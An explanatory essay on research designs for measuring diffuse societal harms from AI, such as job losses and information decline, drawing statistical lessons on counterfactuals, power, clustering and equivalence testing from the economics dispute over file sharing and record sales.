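# Measuring diffuse societal harms from AI: research designs and the lessons of the file-sharing dispute

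## What diffuse harms are and what measuring them requires

A diffuse harm is a loss that is small for each person but large in total because it falls on very many people. Air pollution works this way, and some researchers think AI may too, through its effects on jobs and on the information people rely on. Diffuse harms are hard to measure because no single victim can show what caused their loss. Economists faced this problem in the dispute over whether file sharing reduced record sales.

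Napster, a program that let people copy music files from strangers' hard drives over the internet, appeared in 1999. An injunction in effect closed it in early 2001, and its users moved on to successors such as Kazaa. US album sales peaked in the year Napster arrived and then kept falling, with a pause in 2004, until about 2010. The economist Liebowitz (2014), in *How much of the decline in sound recording sales*, set out the cumulative change since 1999, adjusting revenue for inflation and converting digital singles and subscriptions into albums:

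| Year | US units | US real revenue | Real revenue outside the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | −4.8% | −5.0% | −5.4% |
| 2002 | −22.5% | −19.9% | −15.5% |
| 2005 | −26.3% | −30.7% | −32.7% |
| 2009 | −51.5% | −63.9% | −49.6% |
| 2013 | −53.6% | −70.0% | −61.6% |

Other changes coincided with the fall in music revenue. Apple's iTunes store, which sold single songs off albums, began to matter to industry sales in 2005, and a severe recession started in 2008. Streaming eventually returned the market to growth. In 2016 revenue had its biggest yearly gain since 1998, though Fortune (2017) reported that it was still half its 1999 level. Revenue reached a record $11.5 billion in 2025, according to the RIAA's *Paid Subscriptions Reach $6.4 Billion, 55.3% of Total US Revenue* (2026). The RIAA now reports revenue at wholesale prices, so this figure is not comparable with the older retail ones, and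 it is not adjusted for inflation.

Hardly anyone disputed that record sales had fallen, but researchers disagreed about how much of the fall file sharing caused. Liebowitz converted a dozen studies to a common measure and concluded that most of them imply file sharing caused the entire decline up to about 2005. Oberholzer-Gee and Strumpf (2007), in *The Effect of File Sharing on Record Sales*, matched download logs to album sales, found an effect they could not distinguish from zero, and ruled out a loss above 3 percent of sales. In *The effect of file sharing on record sales, revisited* (2016), they acknowledged that the question was still in dispute.

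This outcome is odd because the industry had weekly sales counts from more than 14,000 stores, one obvious potential cause, and a fall of more than half to explain. Most of the harms people fear from AI would be smaller, and nobody records them nearly as well.

### A loss with no victim to point to

As a hypothetical example, if AI raised the unemployment rate among 10 million young workers from 8 to 8.5 percent, the number of unemployed would rise from 800,000 to 850,000. Each of the 850,000 would have roughly a 6 percent chance of being unemployed because of AI. Employers would have turned them down for ordinary reasons or given no reason. None of them could show that AI was the cause, and interviewing all of them would not identify the 50,000 who would otherwise have had jobs. The harm would be visible only as the difference between the actual number of unemployed and the number there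 would have been without AI, which can't be observed.

*Beyond the Individual* (2021), by the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha, separates three kinds of harm. Individual harm has an identifiable victim. Collective harm is the sum of individual harms to people who share some trait. Societal harm, such as damage to the democratic process, cannot be reduced to either. LSE's *Visualising societal harms of AI* (2023) explains this classification with the example of a person whom prosecutors wrongly charge because a biased facial recognition system picked out the wrong face. Diffuse harm can fall into more than one of Smuha's categories, since the term describes how a loss is distributed. A loss of 50,000 jobs looks like a collective harm. A decline in the reliability of public information looks more like a societal harm, because it also hurts people who never read anything false.

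The same system can cause both individual and diffuse harm. *AI Harms are Societal, Not Just Individual* (Thomas and Bartolo, 2022) describes how Bill Baine went months without unemployment benefits after the facial identification service ID.me failed to recognise him. A journalist eventually helped him resolve the problem. In the three weeks after the switch to ID.me, the number of people receiving benefits also fell by 40 percent. Some of those who dropped off the rolls were presumably fraudsters, but it is unclear how many were genuine claimants, so the size of the harm is also unclear. Thomas and Bartolo compare this to a refinery, where each release of waste matters little but the releases add up, and a neighbour with asthma cannot prove what caused it.

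According to *Collective Societal Risks*, an analysis by Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium), the EU's rules concentrate on technical risk, illegal content and identifiable individual harm. The analysis also finds that effects that build up through repetition and scale mostly fit none of the legal categories.

Catastrophic risk is also distinct from diffuse harm. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) contrasts a decisive route, in which a single superintelligent system causes rapid collapse, with an accumulative one, in which disruptions from many AI systems compound and weaken society's resilience until some trigger causes a collapse it cannot recover from. The accumulative route starts out much like diffuse harm. But 50,000 lost jobs are a harm whether or not a collapse follows, and researchers could in principle count them because they happen in ordinary years, whereas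 a catastrophe that has never occurred provides no cases to count.

### The comparison that someone has to build

The counterfactual is what would have happened to the same people or markets without the technology. Liebowitz gives a toy example in which a firm sells 10 CDs in the year file sharing begins and 8 CDs five years later, an apparent loss of at most 2 sales. If sales would otherwise have grown by 4 percent a year, which was fairly normal in the three decades before Napster, the firm would have sold 12.17 CDs. The true loss is then 4.17, more than twice the visible decline. If sales would instead have fallen to 9 anyway, file sharing accounts for only one lost CD. The estimated loss therefore differs by a factor of about four depending on the assumed counterfactual, even though the sales figures are the same.

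The simplest substitute for the counterfactual is the past. This comparison treats 1999 as the world without file sharing and attributes the whole later drop in music sales to Napster and its successors. It works only if nothing else relevant changed. Otherwise it suffers from confounding, in which a third factor affects both exposure (how open a person, place or firm is to the technology's effects) and outcome, and so makes an effect appear where there is none or hides a real one. For instance, households that went online around 2000 may have started spending their music money on DVDs at the same time.

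Liebowitz (2005), in *Economists Examine File-Sharing and Music Sales*, considered other explanations for the fall in album sales. List prices for CDs had barely moved in real terms. Real disposable income per head rose by $1,582 between 1999 and 2003, which should have added 0.85 albums per person, judging by the past relationship between income and sales. DVD sales did jump in 2000, but rentals fell, and total spending on recorded films showed no break. Concert revenue had its largest real increases in 2000 and 2001, so people had not obviously lost interest in the music. This is a decent argument by elimination, but it depends on the list of explanations being complete. It also relies on an income estimate from a regression that has only 26 yearly observations and explains about a fifth of the variation in album sales.

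Oberholzer-Gee and Strumpf point out that American households without a computer, which can hardly have been downloading, reported spending 43 percent less on CDs in 2004 than in 1999. Something other than file sharing seems to explain this drop, but part of it may reflect a change in which households made up the group. Many households without a computer in 1999 had bought one by 2004, and they were probably keener on music than those that had not.

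Selection is a kind of confounding that arises because people who take up a technology already differ from people who do not. Oberholzer-Gee and Strumpf gave the standard example. File sharing appeals to people with plenty of time and little money, especially students, and they would have bought fewer CDs even if nobody had invented it. Comparing downloaders with everyone else therefore makes file sharing look more harmful than it is. Liebowitz pointed to the opposite bias, that the people most interested in music both buy and download a lot, which makes file sharing look harmless or even helpful. Both kinds of people surely exist, and the raw difference in purchases between downloaders and others does not show which bias is larger.

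Even if two groups start out identical, the technology may affect both of them. A spillover is an effect on the people or things meant to serve as the untreated comparison. Suppose two albums would each have sold 100 copies without file sharing. File sharers pass one around, people talk about it more, and it sells 110 while the other sells 90. A study comparing the two albums would attribute a gain of 20 copies to file sharing, although total sales have not changed. Liebowitz called this a possible fallacy of composition and compared it to advertising, which can greatly help one firm but do little for its industry. Spillovers can also make an effect look smaller than it is. If downloaders burn discs for friends who never go online, the friends buy fewer records too, and the difference between the two groups' purchases understates the damage.

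An identification strategy consists of a source of variation in exposure and the assumptions under which a difference in outcomes counts as an effect of that exposure. Researchers on file sharing compared cities with more and fewer young people online, which assumes that record buying in those cities would otherwise have changed in the same way. One pair used German school holidays, which they assumed changed the supply of files to Americans without changing American demand for records. In *File-Sharing*, Liebowitz (2005) relied on timing. No copying technology had ever spread so fast, and the drop in record sales that followed was the largest in thirty years of data. He argued that chance was an unlikely explanation for two such unusual events in succession, and compared them to the eruption of Mount Tambora in 1815 and the "year without a summer" that followed.

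This logic is reasonable for a shock as large as the Tambora eruption, but not for a half-point rise in youth unemployment. Unemployment moves by that much for many reasons, so detecting an effect of AI requires some other comparison.

### What AI adds to the difficulty

Risk can build up through repeated use of AI, recurring decisions and feedback, without any one event that looks harmful. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, name three reasons why such accumulation is hard to see. One is salience: a dangerous answer from a chatbot is an object that a reviewer can copy and inspect, while a slow change in someone's confidence or willingness to hear other views leaves no such object behind. Another is attribution. If a person becomes more isolated while using an assistant, the assistant may have contributed, or the person may have turned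 to it out of loneliness, or both. The last is measurement, because someone has to choose the outcome, the period and the baseline, and an average can conceal a subgroup that is doing badly. (Slicing the data into subgroups has its own dangers, as they say, since a badly designed search will turn up false findings.)

File sharing had only some of these problems. The issue was salient throughout, as the music industry sued thousands of its customers, and shops counted the outcome, music sales, every week. Exposure was harder to measure. The research firm NPD estimated that Americans downloaded 169 million music files in July 2003, while other estimates for about the same time reached five billion a month, about thirty times as many. Exposure to AI might be expected to be easier to measure, since every exchange with a chatbot passes through some company's servers, but the companies keep those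 records to themselves.

In *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence*, Parikh, McCormick and colleagues (2026) suggest borrowing methods from epidemiologists, who have long studied diffuse harms. Epidemiologists who study diet or air pollution measure exposure in large groups over years and link it to health outcomes. Most experiments on AI test one task in a short session, which Parikh and colleagues liken to studying diet from a single laboratory meal. They separate personal exposure, which comes from a person's own use of AI tools, from ambient exposure, which reaches people through institutions, feeds and other people. For example, an AI system may decide the insurance claim of someone who has never used a chatbot. Non-users are therefore not a clean comparison group, and this spillover problem is more severe than it was in studies of file sharing and record sales.

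Their data also show selection into AI use. In a survey of 1,163 American adults, 73 percent of those without a high school diploma rarely or never used AI, compared with 41 percent of those with at least a bachelor's degree, so a raw comparison of users with non-users is partly a comparison of education levels. Logs from the AI companies would not solve this, because they leave out everyone who does not use the product. Parikh and colleagues compare relying on such logs to studying smoking with data from cigarette buyers only.

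They offer a framework for research, not an estimate of any harm, and note that no nationally representative survey yet links AI use to health outcomes. The analogy with air pollution also has weak points, some of which they raise. The law requires polluters to report in ways that give researchers independent data, but there is no equivalent for chatbots. AI models also change between measurements. Perhaps the biggest difficulty in finding a comparison group is that air pollution varies from town to town, whereas a model update reaches millions of people at once wherever they live. Comparison groups also shrink as adoption spreads, and once AI use is entrenched, hardly anyone is left to compare with.

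### Why theory does not settle the direction

Parikh and colleagues argue that exposure to AI may be good, bad or both, perhaps helpful in moderate doses and harmful in extreme ones. The file-sharing dispute supports this caution, because it was unclear even whether downloads raised or lowered record sales. A free download can replace a purchase, lead someone to discover a band and buy the album, or go to a person who would never have paid. Oberholzer-Gee and Strumpf cited a survey of college students who valued the albums they had bought at $15.91 on average and the ones they had downloaded at $10.66, less than the average price of a CD. Because theory did not settle the direction of the effect, they treated it as an empirical question.

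Liebowitz thought theory left the question less open than that. If candy bars get bigger while their price stays the same, each bar is a better buy, but people may buy fewer because they have had enough sooner. Similarly, listeners who sample music before buying CDs pick albums that suit them better and may need fewer of them. Whether they buy more depends on how strongly demand responds when music in effect gets cheaper. Record companies pay very little to press one more disc, so they should already have set prices at the point where making music effectively cheaper brings in no extra revenue. On that reasoning, even sampling hurts sales. The argument relies heavily on the assumptions that CD prices stay the same and that companies price this well. Liebowitz also held that, because theory and timing both pointed to harm, a study that found none had to meet a higher standard of evidence than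 usual.

Past experience gives some reason to doubt confident predictions of harm. In 1983 Alan Greenspan, testifying for the record industry, warned that home taping threatened its survival. Sales began a decade of growth at about that time, which Liebowitz himself attributes to cassettes making recorded music portable.

Employment is one outcome that AI could either reduce or increase. Suppose AI doubles what each of a firm's ten copywriters can produce. If the firm sells the same amount of copy as before, it needs only five of them. If cheaper copy doubles demand, it needs all ten, and if demand more than doubles, it needs to hire. The technology alone does not determine which of these happens, and the answer may differ between occupations or between new and experienced workers.

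The other is the information ecosystem, meaning the people, sites and platforms that produce, check, distribute and read information. AI helps patients understand medical terms, but it also writes health misinformation that readers cannot tell from misinformation written by people. Substitution and sampling appear here again. A reader who gets an answer from a chatbot may never visit the site that supplied the facts (substitution), or may follow a link to a site they would not otherwise have found (sampling). The net result affects the people who write for these sites, including those who have never used a chatbot.

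## How small an effect a study can detect

Even with a sound comparison group, a study can miss a harm that is smaller than the random variation in its data. Suppose researchers compare two groups of workers who are alike except that AI has reached only one of them. By chance, a few more people in one group will lose their jobs for unrelated reasons, so the difference in job losses between the groups will not quite match AI's true effect. The standard error measures the typical size of that mismatch if the study were repeated many times with new samples.

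A 95 percent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. If researchers repeated the study many times, about 95 percent of such intervals would contain the true effect. They call a result statistically significant at the 5 percent level when the interval excludes zero. Power is the chance of a significant result when the true effect has a given size. The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true effect for which power reaches a chosen level, usually 80 percent.

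### The 2.8 rule

An estimate must lie at least 1.96 standard errors from zero to be statistically significant at the 5 percent level. If the true effect were exactly that large, about half of all estimates would be too small to be significant, so power would be only 50 percent. Estimates fall more than 0.84 standard errors short of the true effect in about 20 percent of studies, so 80 percent power requires a true effect of 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors.

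For two equal groups of *n* people and an unemployment rate *p*, the standard error of the gap is the square root of 2*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. Setting the effect equal to 2.8 standard errors and solving for *n* gives

*n* = 2*p*(1 − *p*) × (2.8 / effect)².

With unemployment at 8 percent and an effect of half a percentage point, the required sample is 0.1472 × 560², or about 46,000 people in each group. A study would need that many to detect the 50,000 lost jobs among 10 million young workers in the earlier example. The formula divides by the square of the effect, so detecting an effect half as large takes four times the sample. Detecting a quarter-point rise takes about 185,000 people in each group, and detecting a tenth of a point takes 1.15 million. Comparing how the gap between the groups changed over time, with fresh samples before and after, doubles these numbers.

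### Why clustered data count for less

The formula treats workers as independent, but people in the same town or occupation are affected by the same events. When a large employer closes, hundreds of them lose their jobs together. The intraclass correlation measures this dependence as the share of the variation in outcomes that comes from differences between groups. At 8 percent unemployment, even a value of 0.01 means that the groups' underlying rates have a standard deviation of about 2.7 points, so a town at 5 or 11 percent would not be unusual.

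If workers come in groups of *m* with an intraclass correlation of ρ, the effective sample is the actual one divided by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ. For groups of 1,000 and a correlation of 0.01, the divisor is 10.99. The 46,000 workers then count as roughly 4,200, and the minimum detectable effect rises from half a point to about 1.7 points. Recruiting more workers from the same 46 groups barely helps, since even an unlimited number would count as only 4,600. To detect half a point again, researchers would need about 500 groups on each side.

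The penalty applies in full when everyone in a group has the same exposure. If AI reached some workers in a town and not others, for reasons unrelated to their prospects, researchers could compare people within the town and the shared shocks would cancel. But a study that scores exposure by occupation gives every bookkeeper the same score, so the smallest effect it can detect depends more on the number of occupations than on the number of workers. This problem is common in economics. Fitzgerald (2024), in *The Need for Equivalence Testing in Economics*, collected 876 estimates from leading journals. The median estimate came from a model with 3,558 observations but only 180 degrees of freedom (roughly, independent pieces of information), largely because of clustering.

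### Advertising, where millions of people were too few

Online advertisers can assign ads at random to millions of people and link the ads to purchases. Researchers studying AI's effects rarely have either advantage. *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (Lewis and Rao, 2013) analysed 25 such experiments with large American retailers and financial firms, which together spent $2.8 million on the ads. Each firm withheld its ads from a control group, and the researchers compared sales or new accounts between the groups.

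A typical retail campaign cost 14 cents per person. With a 50 percent gross margin, it had to raise sales by 35 cents per person to return 25 percent on its cost. That is a 5 percent increase on average sales of $7 per person over the two weeks. Most people bought nothing and a few spent a lot, so individual sales had a standard deviation of $75, and the ads explained only about 0.0005 percent of the variation in sales. With 2 million people split evenly between ads and no ads, the expected estimate is 3.3 standard errors from zero, which is enough to detect the effect. With 200,000 people it is 1.04, and the experiment would miss this profitable campaign 74 percent of the time.

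That test can show only whether the ads had any effect. Showing whether they paid for themselves is harder, because the difference to be detected is smaller. Only three of the 25 experiments could reliably distinguish a 50 percent return from breaking even. To distinguish a 10 percent return from breaking even, the median retail experiment would have had to be 61 times larger. The published version, *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (2015), gives a median confidence interval for the return that is over 100 percentage points wide. Later experiments did somewhat better. *Close Enough?* (2022) covers 1,673 of them, and 75 percent had at least an even chance of detecting a 10 percent rise in the outcome. By the 2.8 rule, an experiment that just met that standard would need a rise of about 14 percent for 80 percent power, nearly three times the rise the typical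 campaign above had to achieve.

Lewis and Rao also explain why large datasets without random assignment do not solve the problem. Advertisers aim ads at likely buyers, so people who see an ad would have bought more than others even without it. In their example, an ad that costs half a cent and earns $30 per extra sale breaks even if it converts one person in 6,000. They calculate that if the people who see it are already 10 percent likelier to buy, this selection bias is 600 times the ad's effect. The figure of 600 is right only if 10 percent means ten percentage points, which is a large gap. If it instead means that 5.5 percent of people who see the ad would have bought anyway, compared with 5 percent of others, the bias is 30 times the effect. That is still too large for a raw comparison of the two groups to measure the effect.

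A larger sample reduces the standard error but not this bias. Suppose a researcher has records on 10 million workers, half of them exposed to AI, and ignores clustering. The standard error of the difference in unemployment between the two halves is then under 0.02 percentage points. A confounder that raises unemployment by 0.1 points in the exposed half would produce an estimate nearly six standard errors from zero, which would look like overwhelming evidence that AI raises unemployment.

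### Significant results from weak studies

Gelman and Carlin (2014) argue in *Beyond Power Calculations* that a significant result is less impressive if it comes from a small, noisy study, because only an exaggerated estimate can be significant in such a study. In the clustered unemployment study, the standard error is about 0.59 points, so an estimate has to reach 1.16 points to be significant. If the true effect is 0.5 points, every significant estimate in the right direction is at least 2.3 times the true effect. These estimates average about 1.5 points, so a true loss of 50,000 jobs would be estimated at almost 150,000.

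Gelman and Carlin recommend a design analysis, which takes a plausible true effect from outside the study and works out what estimates a study with the same standard error would tend to produce. Besides power, it gives the exaggeration ratio (the average factor by which significant estimates overstate the size of the true effect) and the chance that a significant estimate has the wrong sign. The table applies their formulas to a range of true effects.

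| True effect, in standard errors | Power | Average exaggeration if significant | Chance of wrong sign if significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8 | 80% | 1.1 times | close to 0 |
| 2 | about 50% | 1.4 times | close to 0 |
| 1 | 17% | 2.5 times | 1% |
| 0.3 | 6% | 8 times | 19% |
| 0.03 | 5% | 77 times | 46% |

The last two rows come from a study of 2,972 Americans, which reported that 56 percent of the most attractive parents' first children were girls, against 48 percent for other parents. The gap of 8 points was significant, with a standard error of 3.3. Most known influences on the sex ratio at birth change it by about one point or less. If the true gap were one point, a significant result from this study would overstate its size eightfold on average and have the wrong sign about one time in five. For a true gap of 0.1 points, Gelman and Carlin say the study would need a million parents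 or more. That looks like a mistake, since with 500,000 parents on each side the standard error is itself 0.1 points. Reaching their target of a standard error half the size of the effect would take 4 million parents.

*Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors*, by the psychologist Daniël Lakens and several colleagues, criticizes these tools. It argues that wrong-sign rates are an awkward way to handle the real problem that hardly any effect is exactly zero, and it recommends testing whether an effect exceeds some minimum size instead. For exaggeration, it recommends reporting the smallest estimate that could have been significant (1.16 points in the unemployment study) or correcting the estimate for selection. In a reply that Lakens (2025) posted under his blog essay *Type S and M errors as a "rhetorical tool"*, Gelman defended the calculations as a way to understand results that have passed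 a significance filter. He added that he seldom needs them in his own work because he seldom applies that filter. Both sides accept that the filter inflates estimates, and they disagree mostly about which remedy to teach.

### What a null result rules out

Underpowered studies more often fail to reach statistical significance, which means only that zero lies inside the confidence interval. Suppose the clustered study finds a rise in unemployment of 0.2 points, with an interval from about −1.0 to 1.4. The data are then compatible with no effect and also with nearly 140,000 lost jobs among the 10 million. Randomised studies can be underpowered too, as a Polish trial on book piracy was.

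An equivalence test can turn a null result into evidence that an effect is small. Researchers choose a margin, the largest effect they would regard as negligible, and then check whether the whole confidence interval lies inside it. *Replication of "null results"* (2023) describes the standard version, which combines two one-sided tests and therefore uses a 90 percent interval for a test at the 5 percent level. If the margin is half a point and the estimate is 0.1, a study with 46,000 independent workers on each side has an interval from −0.2 to 0.4 and passes. If the same workers are in groups of 1,000, the interval runs from −0.9 to 1.1, so the study shows very little because the interval extends past the margin in both directions.

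Fitzgerald applied such tests to the estimates behind 135 claims of no effect, from 81 articles in the five leading economics journals. Between 36 and 63 percent of the estimates failed, even though he used margins that he calls very lenient. He drew these claims from a larger set of 279 null claims, 73 percent of which were stated without any qualification about significance, size or lack of evidence.

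Fitzgerald's margins are very lenient for diffuse harms. One is 0.2 standard deviations, a common benchmark for a small effect. When unemployment is 8 percent, that is 5.4 percentage points, or 540,000 people out of 10 million. A study could pass this test and still miss a rise in unemployment as large as a recession's. Fitzgerald recommends asking experts or affected parties what size of effect would matter. That seems right here, provided they consider the total effect as well as the effect on each individual.

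Researchers also have to choose the margin, the largest effect they will treat as negligible, before they see the result. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), a study of language models, fixed a margin of 0.4 standard deviations in advance, and the interval for one of its measures, from −0.33 to 0.14, fell within it. But the 195 test items behind that measure came from only 75 prompts, and the paper concedes that the result no longer comfortably clears the margin when the analysis counts prompts instead of items. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) derives its margins from its results. It therefore calls them exclusion bounds, which rule out effects at least that large, and does not claim that smaller effects are negligible.

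The file-sharing dispute can be read the same way. When Oberholzer-Gee and Strumpf ruled out a loss above 3 percent of sales, they relied on the end of an interval, so their claim is only as good as the standard error used to calculate it. Abadie (2020), in *Statistical Nonsignificance in Empirical Economics*, points out that when datasets are large and there is little reason to expect an effect of exactly zero, a non-significant result may carry a lot of information and a significant one may carry little. That holds where the standard error is small compared with the effects people had in mind.

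### Whether tiny effects matter when they add up

Effects that studies can barely detect may still be large enough to matter. The psychologist Robert Abelson used to think that variables explaining almost none of the variation in an outcome were not worth caring about. Abelson (1985), in *A Variance Explanation Paradox*, calculated how much of the variation in whether a major league baseball player gets a hit in a single turn at bat comes from differences in batting skill. True batting averages centre on about .270 with a standard deviation of .025. The variance due to skill is .025², or 0.000625, and the variance due to chance is about 0.197, so skill explains about a third of 1 percent. The median guess among 61 psychologists at Yale was 25 percent.

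Skill matters in baseball because chance averages out over the hundreds of turns at bat in a season. By Abelson's figures, skill would explain about 60 percent of the variation in players' averages over 500 turns. He suggested that the effects of education, advertising and repeated policy decisions might accumulate in the same way. Part of the paradox arises because single yes-or-no outcomes are inherently hard to predict, as the epidemiologist James Hanley objected in a draft reply from 1986. Employment is also a yes-or-no outcome, so a half-point rise in unemployment that amounts to 50,000 jobs in a workforce of 10 million explains less than a hundredth of 1 percent of the variation in who has a job.

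Funder and Ozer (2019), in *Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research*, extended the argument to psychology in general. They consider a correlation of .05 very small for explaining a single event but possibly consequential fairly soon, if the estimate is reliable. They also object to squaring correlations to get "variance explained". If a player wins a nickel when one coin lands heads and a dime when another does, the dime explains 80 percent of the variance in winnings and the nickel 20 percent, although a dime is worth only twice as much.

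Götz and colleagues went further, and argued from an analogy with genetics that psychologists should expect small effects and value them. Primbs et al. (2022) replied that the analogy is misleading and that the argument could become a blanket justification for calling any small effect important. They want each claim that an effect matters at scale or over time to be supported by evidence, or at least by falsifiable reasoning. Some articles have used the argument this way. According to *Not all effects are indispensable*, another reply, 31 of 48 citations of Götz and colleagues were used to justify an effect's importance, and none of the citing articles considered any counterarguments.

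The critics seem right about psychology, but the argument about diffuse harm has two parts that need different support. Adding up effects over people is simple arithmetic, as with the 50,000 lost jobs among 10 million workers, but it multiplies the error as well. For those workers, an estimated rise of 0.1 percentage points with a standard error of 0.18 becomes 10,000 lost jobs, with an interval from 25,000 jobs gained to 45,000 lost. A small bias from selection is multiplied in the same way.

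It is a much bigger assumption that effects add up over time. Suppose one conversation with a chatbot shifts a person's opinion by 0.02 standard deviations. If the shifts simply add, a hundred conversations move it by 2 standard deviations, an enormous change. If a tenth of the accumulated shift fades before each new conversation, the total can never exceed 0.2, and if half of it fades, the limit is 0.04. Researchers can't distinguish these cases with a single-session experiment, however many people take part, because it doesn't measure how fast the effect fades. Abelson noted that stable characteristics, such as summary measures of personality, gain nothing from cumulation. To find out which case holds for chatbots, researchers would have to follow the same people over many conversations and compare them with a group that has had fewer or none.

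## Surveys and city comparisons: the first estimates of file sharing

Most of the economists who first tried to measure the effect of file sharing had no data on who downloaded what. They could ask people what they had downloaded and bought, or check whether record sales fell more in places where more people were online.

### Asking people what they downloaded

Rob and Waldfogel wanted to know whether a person who downloads more music buys less. Comparing albums with each other is no substitute for data on people, because a popular album attracts buyers and downloaders in the same weeks, which makes downloads seem to help sales. In *Piracy on the High C's* (2004), they point out that an album's weekly sales at two competing record chains must also rise and fall together, although hardly anyone buys the same album at both.

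Between December 2003 and February 2004, Rob and Waldfogel surveyed 412 students at the University of Pennsylvania, two New York colleges and a master's programme in Chicago. The students listed the albums they had obtained in the past year. They were also given a list of 261 hit albums that had each sold at least 2 million copies since 1999, and marked which ones they owned and how they had got them. Rob and Waldfogel then compared students of the same sex, race, family income and interest in music. For albums obtained in the past year, each extra download was associated with about 0.2 fewer purchases. The average student had downloaded 1.24 albums and bought 2.61, so without downloading the student would have bought about 2.86, which implies a loss of 9 percent.

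The same comparison showed no effect for hit albums, but this result is fragile. Only about a fifth of the students had fast internet access in 1999, so many must have bought the older hits before they could easily download them. When Rob and Waldfogel compared each student's purchases of hits from different years, they found that each download reduced sales by 0.08, a statistically significant effect.

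Because keen listeners both buy and download a lot, Rob and Waldfogel also used an instrument, a variable that affects the outcome only by shifting use of a technology. Their instruments were the student's college and whether the student had broadband, since many Pennsylvania students lived in wired dormitories and City College in New York had no dormitories. The estimated loss rose to between 0.25 and 0.57 purchases per album downloaded for hits, and between 0.88 and 1.47 for recent albums. The highest estimate, which implies that downloading one album prevents about one and a half purchases, is hard to believe. The colleges also differed in much more than internet access. A quarter of the Pennsylvania students came from families with incomes above $250,000, compared with 1.5 percent at City College, and controlling for income may not remove every related difference.

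The valuations of $15.91 for bought albums and $10.66 for downloaded ones come from a second survey, which asked 92 Pennsylvania students about hit albums only. The students valued 154 of their 592 downloaded albums at $15 or more, $15 being roughly the price of a CD. Rob and Waldfogel assumed that the students would have bought only those 154, so about a quarter of downloads replaced a sale. By this estimate, downloading cut spending on the surveyed albums from $126 to $101 per student and gave each student a gain worth $70. However, the instructions told students that they must have valued anything they bought at its price or more, which pushes up the $15.91 figure.

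In a follow-up survey, 25 students had downloaded all or part of 476 albums and later bought 21 of them, so sampling before buying seems to have been rare in this group. Rob and Waldfogel warn against generalising from any of these samples.

These estimates depend on what students were able and willing to report. Liebowitz argued that even honest people do not know how much they copy or what they would otherwise have bought, and that others will lie about something of doubtful legality. The record industry had begun suing file sharers only months before the student survey. The effect on the estimates depends on the kind of error. If every student reported only half their downloads, the estimated loss per download would double, but the total loss would stay the same. Random errors would pull both estimates towards zero. People may also misunderstand the question. In one American survey, 19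 percent of respondents over 65 said they had downloaded music files to their computer, and Oberholzer-Gee and Strumpf suspect that many were thinking of copying their own CDs.

### A European sample with yes-or-no answers

Zentner (2006), in *Measuring the effect of file sharing on music purchases*, used a much broader sample from an October 2001 postal survey designed to represent people aged 16 and over in seven European countries. The survey recorded whether each person had bought music in the past month and whether they downloaded music files. Among the roughly 15,000 people he analysed, regular downloaders were more likely than others to have bought music, even after he adjusted for the characteristics in the data.

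Zentner then used connection speed and measures of internet sophistication as instruments, and the sign reversed, with file sharing now reducing the probability of buying music by 30 percent. The finding of harm therefore rests entirely on the assumption that fast connections and online skill affect music buying only through file sharing. If people with fast connections in 2001 also bought less music because they spent their evenings on online games, the estimate includes sales lost to the games. If they were unusually keen on music, the true loss was larger than the estimate.

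He calculated that sales in 2002 would have been 7.8 percent higher without downloads, assuming that 15 percent of people downloaded and that downloaders were twice as likely as others to buy. Suppose there are 100 people and each of the 85 non-downloaders buys one album. The 15 downloaders would have bought 30 albums, but file sharing cuts this by 30 percent to 21, so total sales fall by 7.8 percent, from 115 to 106. This means that sales would have been 8.5 percent higher without file sharing. If downloaders were still twice as likely to buy after file sharing had reduced their purchases, sales would have been 11 percent higher without it.

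The yes-or-no data also don't measure changes in quantity, so someone who went from buying five CDs a month to one still counts as a buyer. The sample left out teenagers under 16, who were probably among the keenest downloaders.

### Internet use as a stand-in for downloading

Other researchers used a proxy, a measurable stand-in for downloading, instead of asking people about it. *Testing file sharing's impact on music album sales in cities* (Liebowitz, 2008) used home internet use as the proxy and estimated how album sales changed with it in 99 American cities from 1998 to 2003. The data on internet use came from census surveys of about 130,000 people, and the sales data came from store counts.

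Internet use takes time away from all kinds of entertainment, so this relationship overstates the effect of file sharing. Liebowitz estimated that the internet had reduced television viewing and radio listening by 7 to 13 percent. He subtracted this general effect and attributed the rest to file sharing. He concluded that file sharing had caused the entire decline in record sales, and that without it sales would have grown at close to their historical rate. The measured effect was strongest in the genres that seemed most vulnerable to file sharing.

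The subtraction is sensible, but it works only if the internet, without file sharing, would have reduced record buying as much as it reduced television and radio use. Suppose households that go online buy 35 percent fewer albums and watch 10 percent less television. The method then attributes 25 percentage points to file sharing. But CDs take money as well as time, and a household that has just bought a computer and a monthly internet subscription has less to spend on them. If this expense and other online entertainment would have cut album purchases by 20 percent without any file sharing, the correct figure is 15 points.

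Household studies have the same weakness. In *The Impact of Digital File Sharing on the Music Industry*, Michel (2006) compared CD spending by households with and without computers, and estimated that file sharing might have reduced album sales by up to 13 percent for some consumers. In *(Yet) Another Empirical Analysis of File Sharing*, Pollock objects that computer ownership is correlated with so many other activities and characteristics that downloading can hardly explain the whole difference.

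### How new internet users changed the answer

*Measuring the Effect of Napster on Recorded Music Sales* (Hong, 2013) treated Napster as an event that only internet users experienced. It used difference-in-differences, which compares the change over time in a more exposed group with the change in a less exposed one. If spending on music falls by $5 among internet users and by $2 among everyone else, the estimated effect is a loss of $3. Lasting differences between the groups, such as internet users' higher initial incomes, cancel out.

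Changes in the groups' membership can bias the comparison. Hong's data came from the US Consumer Expenditure Survey for 1996 to 2002, which interviewed a new sample of households each time. *Difference-in-Differences with Compositional Changes* (Sant'Anna and Xu, 2023) uses his study to explain the problem. Early internet users were younger, richer and better educated than average, while later users were more varied and included more households that would never have spent much on music.

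A made-up example shows how large the distortion can be. Suppose that 20 of 100 households are online before Napster and spend $30 a quarter on music, while the 80 offline households spend $15 on average. Then 30 of the offline households, which spend $18 each, go online. No household changes its spending, but the online average falls from $30 to $22.80, because the newcomers spend less than the early users. The offline average falls from $15 to $13.20, because the newcomers spent more than the households that stayed offline. The difference-in-differences estimate is that Napster reduced spending by $5.40 per online household per quarter, when the true effect is zero.

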